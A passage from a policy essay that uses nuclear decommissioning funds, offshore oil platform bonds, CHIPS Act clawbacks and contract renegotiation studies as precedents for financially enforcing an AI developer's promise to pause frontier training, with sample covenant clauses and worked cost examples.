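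The licence gives the NRC leverage over a plant's owner, who needs it to run the plant, needs approval to transfer it, and can't end it until the site is clean. Wyoming also had permits to withhold, but by the time it demanded real financial security, the coal companies couldn't afford any. The NRC asks for small additions to the fund over decades, so it rarely has to choose between closing a plant and accepting a promise with no money behind it.

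Nuclear owners also had advantages that an AI developer lacks. For many years, regulators let utilities add the cost of decommissioning to electricity bills, and most customers had no other supplier. Regulators also let many reactors run for 60 years instead of 40, which gave their funds longer to grow. An AI developer's customers can switch to a rival that doesn't charge for a pause fund, and a dangerous test result could come within months of the first deposit.

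### A pause trust built from revenue

A developer could promise to pay part of its revenue into a trust each quarter:

> (1) Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the Developer will pay 2% of that quarter's revenue to the Trustee. (2) The Trustee will return each payment after three years, unless a pause is in force or the Arbitrator is considering an alleged breach. (3) If the Arbitrator finds that the Developer broke a pause, the Trustee will pay the whole balance to the neutral fund. (4) Any other payment by the Trustee, and any amendment of these terms, requires the Beneficiary's written consent.

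With quarterly revenue of $10 billion, the developer would pay in $200 million a quarter and have $2.4 billion at stake after three years, before interest. If its revenue doubled and stayed there, the stake would double over the next three years. This partly solves the problem that a fixed sum becomes trivial as the company grows. But in a very fast boom, the stake would still lag behind what the developer could gain by training, because it is based on past revenue.

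Clause 4 is stricter than the nuclear rule, which allows a payment if the NRC doesn't respond. A beneficiary might stay silent to avoid a quarrel with the developer, so the money should stay in the trust if it doesn't respond.

The stake would be smallest at the beginning, when a pause might already be necessary. To address this, the developer could borrow from another NRC rule, for spent-fuel stores, which according to the eCFR lets an owner pair a sinking fund with a surety bond that shrinks as the fund grows. The AI developer could buy a $2.2 billion bond when it made its first payment, then reduce the bond by $200 million each quarter. The fund and bond together would total $2.4 billion from the start, and the surety might be more willing to take part because its exposure would fall steadily.

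A private contract can include all of these terms, an independent trustee, limits on investments and regular public reports. But it can't give the beneficiary the NRC's authority to raise the minimum for every company at once, or to stop a rival from operating without a fund. The United States doesn't require a licence to train a frontier model. A developer that stopped paying after the first quarter would risk $200 million, any bond it had bought and a lawsuit, whereas a nuclear owner that refused to fund its trust could lose the right to run its reactor.

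## Decommissioning security for offshore oil platforms

Like the NRC with nuclear owners, the US Interior Department controls offshore oil companies' permission to operate and can demand money in advance for cleanup, but it has used that power sparingly. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*, published in February 2024, reports that the department held about $3.5 billion in supplemental bonds in June 2023, against $40 billion to $70 billion in expected decommissioning costs. For most of the rest, it relied on the companies' financial strength and on a rule that makes earlier owners pay if the current one can't.

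### Who has to remove a platform

Oil companies have drilled more than 55,000 wells and installed more than 7,000 platforms in US federal waters since the 1940s, mostly in the Gulf of Mexico. They lease the seabed from the government, and when a lease ends they generally have a year to plug the wells, remove the platforms and clear the seafloor.

Several companies often hold a lease together, and each is liable for all of the decommissioning, which is called joint and several liability. If three companies own equal shares of a platform that costs $30 million to remove and two go bankrupt, the third owes the full $30 million. A company that sells its share stays liable for the wells and platforms that existed at the time of the sale, but not for anything the buyer adds later.

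The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) set the amount of security that companies had to provide, while a sister agency enforced the cleanup. The Interior Department merged the two in July 2026. Critics said the merger reversed a reform made after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

Leaseholders generally post a base bond in an amount set by regulation. If that isn't enough, BOEM's regional director can require supplemental assurance, such as a larger bond. For years, BOEM could waive the supplement if at least one company on the lease passed a financial strength test. The waiver worked much like self-bonding in coal mining. In 2015, GAO found that waivers had left about $33 billion of cleanup costs uncovered.

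Enforcement was also weak. In June 2023, more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf were overdue for decommissioning, over 75% of those that had come due. GAO found that the enforcement agency rarely imposed fines, and called the agency's citations "essentially warnings". BOEM had never disqualified an operator solely for failing to decommission, and a disqualified company could qualify again under a new name.

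### Fieldwood's two bankruptcies

In 2013 Fieldwood Energy bought a large group of Gulf properties from Apache, another oil company. Apache would still be liable for removing the old platforms if Fieldwood failed, so it asked for security of its own. Fieldwood had to provide about $500 million in letters of credit, some of which it later replaced with surety bonds, and part of its revenue went into a trust. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas describes these terms in *Zurich American Insurance Company v. Apache Corporation* (2024). The $500 million was about a seventh of the amount that BOEM held for all federal waters in 2023.

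Fieldwood first went bankrupt in February 2018, with a plan to cut its debt by $1.6 billion (ABI, *Fieldwood Energy Files for Chapter 11 Bankruptcy Protection*). It emerged two months later and bought Noble Energy's deepwater assets in the Gulf for $480 million (Davis Polk, *Fieldwood Energy emergence from chapter 11*). The purchase added to the wells that somebody would eventually have to plug.

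It filed again in August 2020, after oil prices fell during the pandemic. By then it had interests in more than 300 platforms and 1,000 wells, and owed its lenders nearly $2 billion, according to its law firm, Weil. A news report reposted by Park Indymedia put its cleanup duties at more than $7 billion.

The plan that took effect in August 2021 divided the company roughly according to who would pay for the cleanup. Southwick (2024), in *Swiss Re Corporate Solutions America Insurance Co. v. Fieldwood Energy III, L.L.C*, describes the main steps:

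- New companies bought some of the oil and gas assets for about $1.03 billion in a credit bid, in which lenders pay by giving up debt they are owed.
- Fieldwood split what remained among several successors. One of them, FWE I, took the old Apache properties, and could use Apache's security to clean them up.
- Fieldwood abandoned other leases after reaching agreements with the government, which left earlier owners and co-owners to deal with them.

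Several earlier owners objected. Shell said that letting Fieldwood abandon the leases would set "a troubling precedent" for other companies that wanted to avoid cleanup costs, according to Offshore Engineer's *Oil Firms Challenge Fieldwood's Reorganization Plan*. The objectors also doubted that the successors would have enough money. The government and some earlier owners settled.

The bankruptcy judge would have treated an environmental objection from the government as a veto. The government didn't object, largely because the plan made more companies responsible for the old wells. GAO expected earlier owners, co-owners or a successor company to meet many of the liabilities. But the bankruptcy left some orphaned wells without enough security, and taxpayers may have to pay to decommission them.

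### The claims on the sureties

A surety that pays a claim normally acquires the rights of whoever it paid and can use them to recover the money, which is called subrogation. Fieldwood's bankruptcy plan took that right away from some of the sureties that had issued its bonds. The buyers wanted assets free of old claims, and the bankruptcy judge found that the sale would probably collapse otherwise, costing Fieldwood's estate about $350 million. A federal appeals court let the plan stand in 2024 because the sureties had failed to get the sale postponed while they appealed. A surety that backed an AI developer's pause could lose its subrogation rights in the same way, and would probably charge more to cover the risk.

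Apache's sureties tried to avoid paying at all. Under two of their bonds, a payment request from Apache was "conclusive proof" that the money was due, and the sureties waived every defence. All four sureties had settled their objections to the bankruptcy plan in 2021. Yet in June 2023, after Apache began drawing on money set aside for the cleanup, they sued to cancel their obligations. A state court refused to block Apache. The bankruptcy court then declared the lawsuit void and, in September 2024, ordered the sureties to pay Apache's legal fees.

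The strict wording and the settlement protected Apache, but the parties were still in court 15 months after the lawsuit began. The sample covenant brings in an arbitrator after 180 days, so a pause could end long before a similar dispute was resolved. The delay matters less for deterrence if the developer expects the bond to pay eventually.

In another case, Linder Oil went bankrupt and its surety, Lexon, paid the government more than $11 million, which the government passed to earlier leaseholders. Lexon tried to recover the money from them and lost in August 2025, according to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Surety Cannot Recover From Former Offshore Lessees*. Lexon asked the US Supreme Court to take the case in June 2026.

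### The 2024 rule and its reversal

Interior had tried to strengthen the system before. In 2016 BOEM issued guidance that would have required more security, and GAO marked its 2015 recommendation as complete. BOEM delayed the guidance in January 2017 and rescinded it in 2020. It then relied on lenient interim procedures. Even if BOEM had fully applied them, it would have held only about $460 million in security.

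In April 2024 BOEM adopted a rule that it expected to produce $6.9 billion in new security. A company could avoid posting more if it or a co-owner had a credit rating of at least BBB−, or if the oil and gas left in a lease was worth at least three times the cleanup cost. BOEM would no longer consider an earlier owner's wealth. Existing leaseholders could spread the payments over three years.

Small companies would have borne about $6 billion of the total, according to Bailey (2026), in *BOEM proposes reduction of assurance costs*. Talos Energy had warned that the proposed requirements would leave small businesses with less capital for production and cleanup, and Beacon Offshore Energy had warned that the requirements would reduce oil and gas production in the Gulf. In June 2024 several states and industry associations sued in Louisiana. In April 2025 the Trump administration and the plaintiffs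 asked the judge to put the case on hold, and he agreed the same day.

BOEM had still not demanded any security under the rule when it proposed a replacement in March 2026. BOEM's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026) (OCS is the outer continental shelf, the seabed under federal waters) would change the main terms as follows:

| | 2024 rule | 2026 proposal |
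|---|---|---|
| Lowest credit rating that avoids a demand | BBB− | BB− |
| Can an earlier owner's rating count? | No | Yes |
| Chance that the required amount covers the cleanup | 70% | 50% |
| Security needed to suspend a demand during an appeal | The full amount demanded | None |
| Total supplemental security | $7.0 billion | $798 million |
| Companies' yearly premiums | $567 million | $59 million |

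Under the proposal, BOEM would require less than a quarter of the security it held in 2023. The required amount would be about 2% of $35 billion, BOEM's lower estimate of total cleanup costs. Most of the reduction comes from counting earlier owners.

BOEM argues that the weaker credit rating adds little risk, because on average 0.87% of companies rated BB− default within a year, compared with 0.21% of those rated BBB−. But platforms can stand for decades, and if the yearly rate stayed at 0.87%, about 8% of the companies would default within ten years. BOEM reviews companies at least once a year and could demand a bond after a downgrade, but by then the company might be unable to afford one, as happened with coal mines in Wyoming.

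Comments on the proposal closed on 15 May 2026, according to BOEM's *Financial Assurance Requirements for the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*. Interior doesn't appear to have issued a final rule since. The law firm Bracewell (2026) called the proposal the latest "pendulum swing" after nearly a decade of changes.

### Why Interior asked for so little

The Interior Department already had the authority to require financial assurance. When a Senate bill proposed an escrow account for every offshore lease, the department objected in testimony titled *Pending Legislation* that its existing power was broad and that the bill would replace a flexible system with rigid rules.

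That flexibility made it easy to require less security. In its 2026 proposal, BOEM states that it wants to free up capital for drilling, and it cites the companies' warnings about production. Earlier delays had other causes too. GAO blamed slow analysis and disagreements within the government about priorities and how much risk to accept.

The warnings were plausible, since smaller oil and gas producers cut their output by about 5% when Texas extended its bonding rule to all producers. A regulator might reasonably accept some added risk to taxpayers in exchange for more oil. But BOEM left a full estimate of that risk for the final rule, even though it had calculated that companies would save $508 million a year in premiums.

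An AI developer could make the same complaint about a pause stake, since money in escrow can't buy chips. A government that wants its companies to lead in AI would be inclined to listen. It might reduce the stake long before any pause began, when the developer had no reason yet to ask for relief from the duty to pause. Congress could make such a reduction harder by writing the formula for the stake into law, so that an agency couldn't lower it alone.

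The 2024 rule requires a company to post the full security BOEM demands while it appeals the demand, and this is also worth copying. Appeals can take years, and a company that had posted nothing might go bankrupt before it lost. A developer that disputes the size of its stake should likewise have to post the full amount first, and get the excess back if it wins. Oil companies objected that the rule would tie up their money for years even if they were right, so a developer's appeal would need a short deadline.

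### The industry's case for relying on earlier owners

The industry's best evidence is that bankrupt companies have left little cleanup work to the public. Opportune (2026), a consultancy whose study supports the industry's position, counted 12 offshore bankruptcies since 2016, involving about $8.4 billion in future cleanup costs. Only about $109 million of that, or 1.3%, had no responsible company left to pay it. In a joint letter with other groups, the Independent Petroleum Association of America (IPAA (2026)) argued that existing law already protected taxpayers from almost all of these costs.

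Earlier owners also have a reason to choose buyers carefully and demand security, as Apache did. They know the wells and can negotiate terms to suit the risk. If the government demands a bond as well, the buyer may pay twice to cover the same work.

This is a strong case, but the protection from holding earlier owners liable has gaps. Earlier owners aren't liable for platforms that the buyer built, and some properties never had an earlier owner. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management reports that losses from such properties have increased recently. Earlier owners can also dispute their share while a platform decays. Off California, three former operators appealed against orders concerning two badly corroded platforms, Hogan and Houchin, but agreed to maintain them in the meantime.

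Not every oil company supports the change. Chevron, which often sells old properties and stays liable for them, estimates that other owners' defaults could cost it about $2 billion, according to Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog about offshore regulation. The blog also quotes the objection that BOEM has no clear way to get enough financial information about every earlier owner.

Relying on Chevron protects taxpayers, but a current owner with few assets still couldn't pay a judgment, so it has little reason to be careful. A pause covenant needs to influence the company that decides whether to train, so a wealthy guarantor is enough only if it can also influence that decision.

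### Joint liability for an AI developer's pause

Joint liability would be most useful against a developer that tried to escape its covenant by moving its models and chips to a new company. Peabody shed many of its coal obligations by transferring them to a weaker company. Under a rule like the offshore one, the original developer would remain liable if the new company broke the pause, so it would want security from that company before transferring anything. Offshore law excuses a seller from liability for what the buyer builds later. The covenant would have to go further, because the breach would be training done by the new company after the transfer.

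If the developer rents its computers, the cloud provider is the most promising outside guarantor, because it can switch them off. Suppose a provider would earn $100 million by supplying a forbidden training run, and the developer would owe $1 billion if anyone proved the breach. If the provider were jointly liable for that sum, it would have a financial reason to refuse.

That reason would be weak if the developer later reimbursed the provider. With a 50% chance of proof and a 5% chance that the developer couldn't reimburse it, the provider's expected loss would be only $25 million, so it would still profit from the run. If the contract instead made the provider pay $300 million that it could never recover, its expected loss would be $150 million, and it would do better to refuse.

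The provider would also need the right to check what its customer was running. It should not be liable if it promptly reported suspicious activity and cut off access when the arbitrator asked. Otherwise, it might prefer not to look, or might help the developer hide a breach to avoid paying.

Investors are harder to bind because shareholders normally risk only the money they put in. A large investor could sign a guarantee for part of the stake, but someone who buys a few shares on the stock exchange won't. It would also be hard to justify holding investors liable after they sell. An oil company that sells its share leaves behind a platform that must be removed, whereas an investor might sell a year before the developer decides to break a pause.

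A guarantee would work best if it came from an investor with a seat on the developer's board, who could learn about a planned breach and oppose it. Such an investor would want a higher return for taking the risk, and might instead invest in a rival that asked for no guarantee. A law requiring guarantees from the major investors in every frontier developer would remove the rival's advantage, at least among companies subject to it.

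## Repayment conditions in the CHIPS Act and other subsidies

A government could give a developer something it wants and take it back if the developer breaks a pause, instead of asking the developer or its investors to post a stake. The closest American precedent is the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion for semiconductor factories in the United States. A company that accepts a subsidy must promise not to expand its chipmaking in China for ten years, with exceptions for older chips, and can lose the whole award if it breaks the promise. No chipmaker appears to have lost an award this way. But the Commerce Department has revised many of the awards, and in August 2025 it released Intel from most of the conditions on its award in return for shares.

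### The promise not to expand

The U.S. Code's section *Semiconductor incentives* requires each company to sign an agreement with the Commerce Department by the day it receives its award. For the next ten years, the agreement bars the company and its corporate group from any "significant transaction" that materially expands their capacity to make chips in China or another "foreign country of concern", such as Russia or Iran.

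The exceptions cover "legacy" chips, which include processors of the 28-nanometre generation or older. A company can keep using its existing legacy plants, and can add legacy capacity that predominantly serves the local market. The Department of Commerce's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) turned these phrases into thresholds:

| Term | Definition in the 2023 rule |
|---|---|
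| Material expansion | New production space that raises a plant's capacity by more than 5% |
| Significant renovations | New space that raises a legacy plant's capacity by 10% or more in total, which ends its exemption as an existing plant |
| Predominantly serving a market | At least 85% of the output, by value, ends up in products used in that country |
| Significant transaction | Left to each company's agreement |

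The department had proposed to treat transactions totalling $100,000 over the whole term as significant. Companies said this was far too low for such an expensive industry, and the department dropped the figure.

The Commerce Department also changed how it measured factory expansion after companies pointed out that routine equipment upgrades can raise output. It agreed to count only increases that come from added space, partly because floor space is much easier to monitor than output. A pause covenant could similarly limit the number of chips a developer assigns to training, because outsiders could count those chips but would struggle to measure how much a model had improved.

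The 2023 rule defined expansion as an increase in the capacity of an existing plant, so a company could argue that it was free to build a new one. The Department of Commerce closed this gap in December 2023. A ban on further training of a model that failed a test would have a similar gap, because the developer could start a new model from scratch. The sample covenant avoids this by covering any model of similar or greater capability.

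The expansion limit remained in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions* in mid-2026.

Under a separate condition, the technology clawback, a company must repay its full award if it knowingly does joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or licenses technology to one, in a field that the department has identified as a security risk. Most companies based in China count as such entities. A company that deliberately avoids learning the facts is also treated as acting knowingly. The rule exempts patent licences, work on technical standards, and existing joint research that the company listed in its agreement.

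Congress applied the technology clawback only to the company that received the award. The department worried that a recipient could have a sister company do the forbidden research, so it said each agreement would include measures to prevent this.

### Notice, review and recovery

A company must notify the department before any significant transaction that might expand its capacity in a country of concern, even if it thinks an exception applies. Its chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify the notice. The department can also open a review on its own, for example after an outside tip.

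The department has 90 days to make an initial decision. The company then has 14 days to ask for reconsideration, and the department has 60 days to respond. If the department still refuses, the company has 45 days to prove that it has abandoned the plan. The process can take 209 days, or longer if the department asks for more information or Congress fails to fund the government.

That timetable is reasonable for a chip factory, which takes years to build. A frontier developer could finish a training run in 209 days, so a pause condition would have to forbid training during the review.

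If the company goes ahead anyway, the department must recover the full award. It can waive repayment only if the company agrees to measures that reduce the security risk. Interest starts on the date of the department's final decision. A chipmaker that received $5 billion and broke its promise three years later would therefore repay $5 billion but keep whatever it had earned with the money, which at 5% a year would be at least $750 million. A pause condition should charge interest from the day the developer received the aid.

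### Milestones and profit sharing

The CHIPS Act also requires the department to set dates for starting and finishing each project, and to recover progressively more of the award if the company is late. The department can waive the recovery only for delays the company could not have foreseen or controlled, and must tell Congress within 15 days.

In practice, the department protects itself mainly by withholding each instalment until the company proves that it has reached a milestone, such as finishing a building or installing equipment. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) explains that each award contains three kinds of date. There is no penalty for missing an "anticipated" date. A company that misses a "due date" loses the instalment, and if it misses the "clawback date" for the whole project, the department can demand earlier instalments back.

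By April 2026, 11 companies had completed 24 milestones, all by their due dates. The department had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42% of the grants it had awarded, so it could still withhold more than half of the money. But 60% of what it had paid had gone to Intel, mostly under revised terms that removed Intel's milestones.

As of July 2025, companies had also agreed to share profits above a set threshold with the government on 27 of 40 projects. This lets the government recover some money if a subsidy was too generous. The department later removed the requirement for two projects and revised it for a third.

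Profit sharing might help enforce a pause because the payment grows with the developer's gain. A developer could promise half of its revenue from any model it trained during a pause. But it would probably dispute which revenue came from that model, especially if it had used the model to improve others.

### Enforcement so far

As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) had found no award that the government had publicly rescinded or reduced. This doesn't show that the threat of repayment works. American export controls already made it hard to build advanced chip factories in China, so many companies gave up little by promising not to expand there. The records that companies submit are also confidential, and the law requires the department to report violations to Congress but not to the public.

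The department's monitoring may also have been weak. GAO's *Federal Awards* (2025) examined how several programmes prevent fraud and waste. According to MeriTalk, the report found that the CHIPS programme had no documented procedures for monitoring its controls, and that the department had not considered audits to find and recover overpayments.

The department did take back most of the money it had paid to Natcast, a non-profit with $7.4 billion in awards to run a research centre. In August 2025 it declared the agreement void on the grounds that Natcast's creation had violated federal law. It didn't accuse Natcast of breaking the agreement's conditions. Natcast closed the next month, and $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for costs such as leases. An AI developer that saw this might doubt that promised aid would arrive, and so give up less to get it.

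Most changes to the awards came through negotiation. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 to scrap the CHIPS Act. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government should pay 4% or less of a project's cost. Micron and TSMC brought their awards below that level by promising to invest more, and Micron received an extra $275 million. Samsung's award of about $4.7 billion was 12.8% of its planned investment, and the company has not announced any change.

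By April 2026, the department had amended its agreements with 14 companies. Many of the changes were minor, but one company got later clawback dates for two projects, which are now due two years later than planned. The company told GAO that it wanted to add a third project that it could open sooner. That may well have been a good trade for the public, but it also let the company delay the first two projects without missing a deadline.

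### Intel's grant becomes a shareholding

Intel won a $7.865 billion grant in November 2024 for six projects. In February 2025 it postponed the opening of a factory in Ohio from 2026 to 2030. Six months later, the government agreed to pay the rest of the grant early and take shares in the company. Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025) reported Lutnick's argument that the government should get equity for the money because the Biden administration had already committed it.

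Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August sets out the deal. The government would pay $5.7 billion from the grant and $3.2 billion from a separate programme for secure military chips. Intel would issue up to 433 million shares, about a tenth of the company, with 159 million of them in escrow until the military money arrived. A second filing, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, lists the conditions that the department dropped and kept:

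| Dropped | Kept |
|---|---|
| Project milestones | Limits on expanding chipmaking in countries of concern |
| Sharing of cash flow above a threshold | Limits on joint research and licensing |
| Workforce policies beyond what the law requires | Ban on using the grant for dividends, share buybacks or foreign plants |
| Most other restrictions | Limits on selling control of Intel to prohibited buyers |

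The department treated all six projects as complete because Intel had already spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Intel was still building the Ohio factory in June 2026.

Intel said that removing the clawback on the $2.2 billion it had already received would "create permanency of capital". An AI developer would want the same assurance before spending a subsidy on a data centre, so it would have a good commercial reason to negotiate the removal of a pause condition, even if it had no plans to break it.

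Encouragingly, the limit on expansion in China, the condition that most resembles a pause, survived. This may be mainly because both parties supported it. Congress had written the limit into law, but it had also required the department to set completion dates and recover money for delays, and the department still redefined completion as spending. Intel warned its investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could still find the whole deal unauthorised.

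The deal also includes a five-year warrant that penalises a specific decision. If Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%, the government can buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. Intel's finance chief said the deal was meant to discourage the company from selling the business, according to the Congressional Research Service.

At Intel's share price of about $25 at the time, exercising the warrant would have given the government a gain of roughly $1.2 billion at the other shareholders' expense, or about 1% of Intel's market value of $108 billion (Fortune, 2025). If the share price fell below $20, the warrant would be worth very little and Intel could sell the foundry with almost no penalty. A pause warrant with an exercise price near zero would avoid this problem.

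Taking ordinary shares in an AI developer would be worse. As a shareholder in Intel, the government now profits when the company grows. If it owned a tenth of a frontier developer, it would lose money whenever it enforced a pause that reduced the developer's value.

### Lordstown and Foxconn

Ohio gave General Motors about $60 million in tax credits for its car factory at Lordstown, and in return the company promised to keep the factory running until at least 2027. General Motors stopped production there in 2019. Because Ohio had already paid, it had to ask for its money back. The state's attorney general wanted a full refund, but in 2020 the state settled for $28 million and a promise from the company to spend $12 million on local projects.

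Even requiring General Motors to repay the credits in full would probably not have kept the Lordstown factory open. The company expected the restructuring that closed Lordstown and several other plants to improve its annual cash flow by $6 billion, or 100 times the value of the credits.

Wisconsin arranged to pay Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, only after the company hired workers. In 2017 the state offered up to $2.85 billion in tax credits for a $10 billion display factory with as many as 13,000 workers. Foxconn missed its hiring target in 2018. In 2019 it needed at least 520 workers to qualify, and the state counted 281. Wisconsin paid nothing for either year. In 2021 the two sides agreed on a much smaller project with credits of up to $80 million.

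Local governments near the site had less protection, because they had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on land, roads and water pipes. Their best safeguard was Foxconn's promise to pay property tax as if its development were worth at least $1.4 billion, whatever it built.

Both states made the company bear some of the cost of failing to deliver, but neither got what it was promised. Wisconsin's approach saved far more public money, and the state didn't have to collect anything from Foxconn.

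There appears to be no reliable national figure for how often governments enforce clawbacks. *Money-Back Guarantees for Taxpayers* (2012), by the subsidy-tracking group Good Jobs First, found that about three-quarters of 238 state programmes had some penalty for companies that missed their targets, but few published how often they used it. A count of refunds would also be misleading, because governments often amend an agreement before the company defaults, as the Commerce Department did when it moved clawback dates.

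### A pause condition on aid to an AI developer

AI developers want several things that the federal government controls. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centres and the power plants to supply them. The government could also offer electricity, loans, or time on its own supercomputers. Each would give it something to withhold and something to recover:

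| Aid | What the government could withhold | What it could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Permission to keep operating on the site, or a new lease | Any discount on past rent |
| Electricity | Future supply | Any discount on power already used |
| Loan | Instalments not yet paid | The outstanding debt and the interest saved |
| Computing time | Future access | The value of time already used |

A condition on land and electricity might read:

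> The Department will lease the Site to the Developer for ten years and supply it with up to 500 megawatts of power. During a pause, neither the Developer nor any affiliate will train a covered model, at the Site or anywhere else. If the Tester reports evidence of a breach, the Department will immediately reduce the supply to the amount needed to serve existing customers. An arbitrator will review the reduction within 14 days. If the arbitrator confirms the breach, the reduction will last for two years, and the Developer will repay all discounts with interest from the date it received them.

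Clause 2 has to apply beyond the site because a developer with several data centres could otherwise do the forbidden training at another one. The CHIPS Act similarly covers a recipient's corporate group and its factories abroad. Clause 3 protects customers, such as hospitals, that depend on the developer's finished models. It would also leave the developer some power that it could divert to training, so inspectors would still need access to the site.

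A developer that expected to break a pause could refuse the aid, and a rich developer might not need it. A repayment condition would be most useful on aid that is hard to buy elsewhere, such as a large supply of electricity delivered early.

### Why recovery is a weak threat

Recovering a subsidy can at most put a developer back where it would have been without one. Suppose a developer received $8 billion, slightly more than Intel's original grant, and could gain $20 billion by breaking a pause. Even if it were certain to be caught, it could repay the $8 billion and still be $12 billion better off. With a 50% chance of being caught, its expected repayment would fall to $4 billion.

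CHIPS awards are large relative to the value of chipmakers but small relative to that of the most valuable AI developers. Intel's grant was worth about 7% of the company when the government converted it into shares. The same sum would have been about 0.5% of Anthropic's value when it listed. A contract could require the recipient to repay twice the subsidy, but courts might refuse to enforce the extra amount because it is a penalty, unless Congress authorised it.

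A loan gives the government less leverage than its size suggests, because a developer with good credit could repay it by borrowing elsewhere and would lose only the discount on interest. On a $5 billion loan at two percentage points below the market rate, that discount would be worth about $100 million a year.

Withholding the power can cost the developer much more than the government spent. If the 500 megawatts came at $20 per megawatt-hour below the market price, the discount would be worth about $88 million a year. If the site held $15 billion of chips with a useful life of five years, and the developer could not find another power supply, each idle year would waste about $3 billion of equipment, or 34 times the discount. Clause 3 leaves some power for existing customers, so the loss would be smaller, but it would probably still far exceed the subsidy.

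The threat of withholding electricity also remains effective throughout the contract, because the developer needs electricity every day. The last instalment of a grant, by contrast, may arrive years before a dangerous test result.

### The legal advantage of withholding

A government that withholds a benefit because the developer failed to meet a condition usually avoids the penalty doctrine. Withholding money is also procedurally simpler than recovering it. Under the CHIPS rule, the Commerce Department can suspend payments after an initial finding of a violation, but it can't recover money until it makes a final finding. If the company then refuses to pay, the government has to collect a debt, perhaps through a lawsuit.

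When the government withholds aid, the developer has to sue. Contract claims for large sums against the United States generally go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but usually can't order an agency to keep performing a contract. In April 2025 the US Supreme Court indicated that a dispute over cancelled education grants probably belonged there too. A developer might eventually win damages, but its data centre would be short of power in the meantime.

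The same advantage makes withholding easy to abuse. An administration could allege a breach to punish a developer that had criticised it. The tester and arbitrator in clause 3 reduce that risk, as long as the agency can't dismiss them. Without them, a careful developer might reasonably reject the aid.

An agency also needs authority from Congress for the conditions it sets. The government can't always use a benefit to control what a recipient does outside the programme. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that required American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive money to fight AIDS. The rule violated their freedom of speech because it controlled what they said outside the funded work.

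A developer could cite that case against clause 2 and argue that training a model at its own data centre is a form of speech. The argument looks weak, since a pause restricts the use of computers and doesn't make anyone profess a belief, but no court has settled it. If a court struck out clause 2 as it applies to training elsewhere, the developer could keep using the government's cheap electricity to serve its customers and train the forbidden model at another site.

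## Renegotiation and waiver once the promise becomes costly

A developer that wants to escape a pause covenant can ask the other side to release it, and so may not need to win in court. By the time a test result triggers the pause, the developer may have far more to gain from training than it did when it signed. The counterparty may prefer cash or a better model to a pause that mostly protects people outside the contract. OpenAI and Microsoft bargained away a clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it took effect. When Anthropic refused to drop limits on how the Pentagon could use its models, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts.

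### Why both sides may gain from a waiver

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house that is worth $16,000 to anyone else. To hold the price down, the buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so the seller should give in. But the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if the third party refuses. The third party would win nothing from that sale, so he is better off accepting. Schelling concluded that such a contract mostly moves the bargaining to the third party. It helps only if that person is harder to reach or less willing to negotiate.

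Oliver Hart and John Moore examined a similar weakness in ordinary contracts in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). A buyer and seller can't describe every future situation, and can't rule out agreeing new terms once they know which one has arisen. The original contract mainly determines what each side can insist on if the talks fail. In the model, both sides invest too little beforehand, because each expects to share the benefit of its investment with the other when they renegotiate. A developer that expects to pay for release from a pause has a related reason to neglect the safeguards that would shorten it.

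Suppose an investor holds a covenant that pays it $3 billion if the developer trains during a six-month pause. Training through those months would be worth $900 million to the developer. The investor thinks the pause makes its own investment safer, which it values at $50 million. The table shows what each side gains or loses, assuming that the investor can prove any breach:

| Outcome | Developer | Investor |
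|---|---|---|
| The developer pauses | $0 | $50 million |
| The developer trains and pays the penalty | −$2.1 billion | $3 billion |
| The investor waives the pause for $475 million | $425 million | $475 million |

The developer won't breach, so the investor won't collect the $3 billion. If the developer paid the investor between $50 million and $900 million for a waiver, both would be better off than with a pause, and $475 million would split the gain equally. Raising the penalty to $30 billion wouldn't change this, because a larger stake discourages a breach but not a waiver.

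If the training also exposed the public to an expected loss of $2 billion, the waiver would leave everyone together $1.15 billion worse off than the pause would. But the public has no part in negotiating the waiver. An investor that owned a tenth of the developer might not even ask for a payment, since its share of the gain from training would be $90 million.

### How often parties reopen real contracts

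Michael Roberts and Amir Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of Financial Contracts*, studied private loans to listed American companies. Lenders and borrowers renegotiated more than 90% of the long-term loans before they came due. They rarely did so because the borrower was in distress, and more often because the old terms no longer suited the borrower's prospects or the state of the credit markets.

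This figure includes larger loans and later repayment dates that both sides wanted, so it doesn't measure leniency. But it suggests that a lender with a pause covenant in a five-year loan will probably renegotiate with the developer before the loan ends. The lender can then trade away the covenant, among other terms, for a higher interest rate.

Governments also reopen contracts with companies they depend on. J. Luis Guasch's *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004), a World Bank study, covered more than 1,000 concessions in Latin America and the Caribbean, under which companies ran services such as toll roads and water systems. The parties renegotiated 30% of all concessions, 55% of those in transport and 74% of those in water, mostly at the companies' request. On average, the first renegotiation came about two years after the award, although many concessions were meant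 to last for decades.

Guasch suspected that some companies bid too low because they expected to negotiate better terms once the government relied on them. A developer could similarly accept a strict pause clause to win a contract, then ask the agency to soften it when thousands of officials use the developer's models every day.

An independent regulator may make renegotiation less likely. The parties renegotiated 17% of concessions where a regulator already existed, compared with 61% where none did. Countries with regulators probably differed in other ways, so the regulators may not account for the whole gap.

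### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

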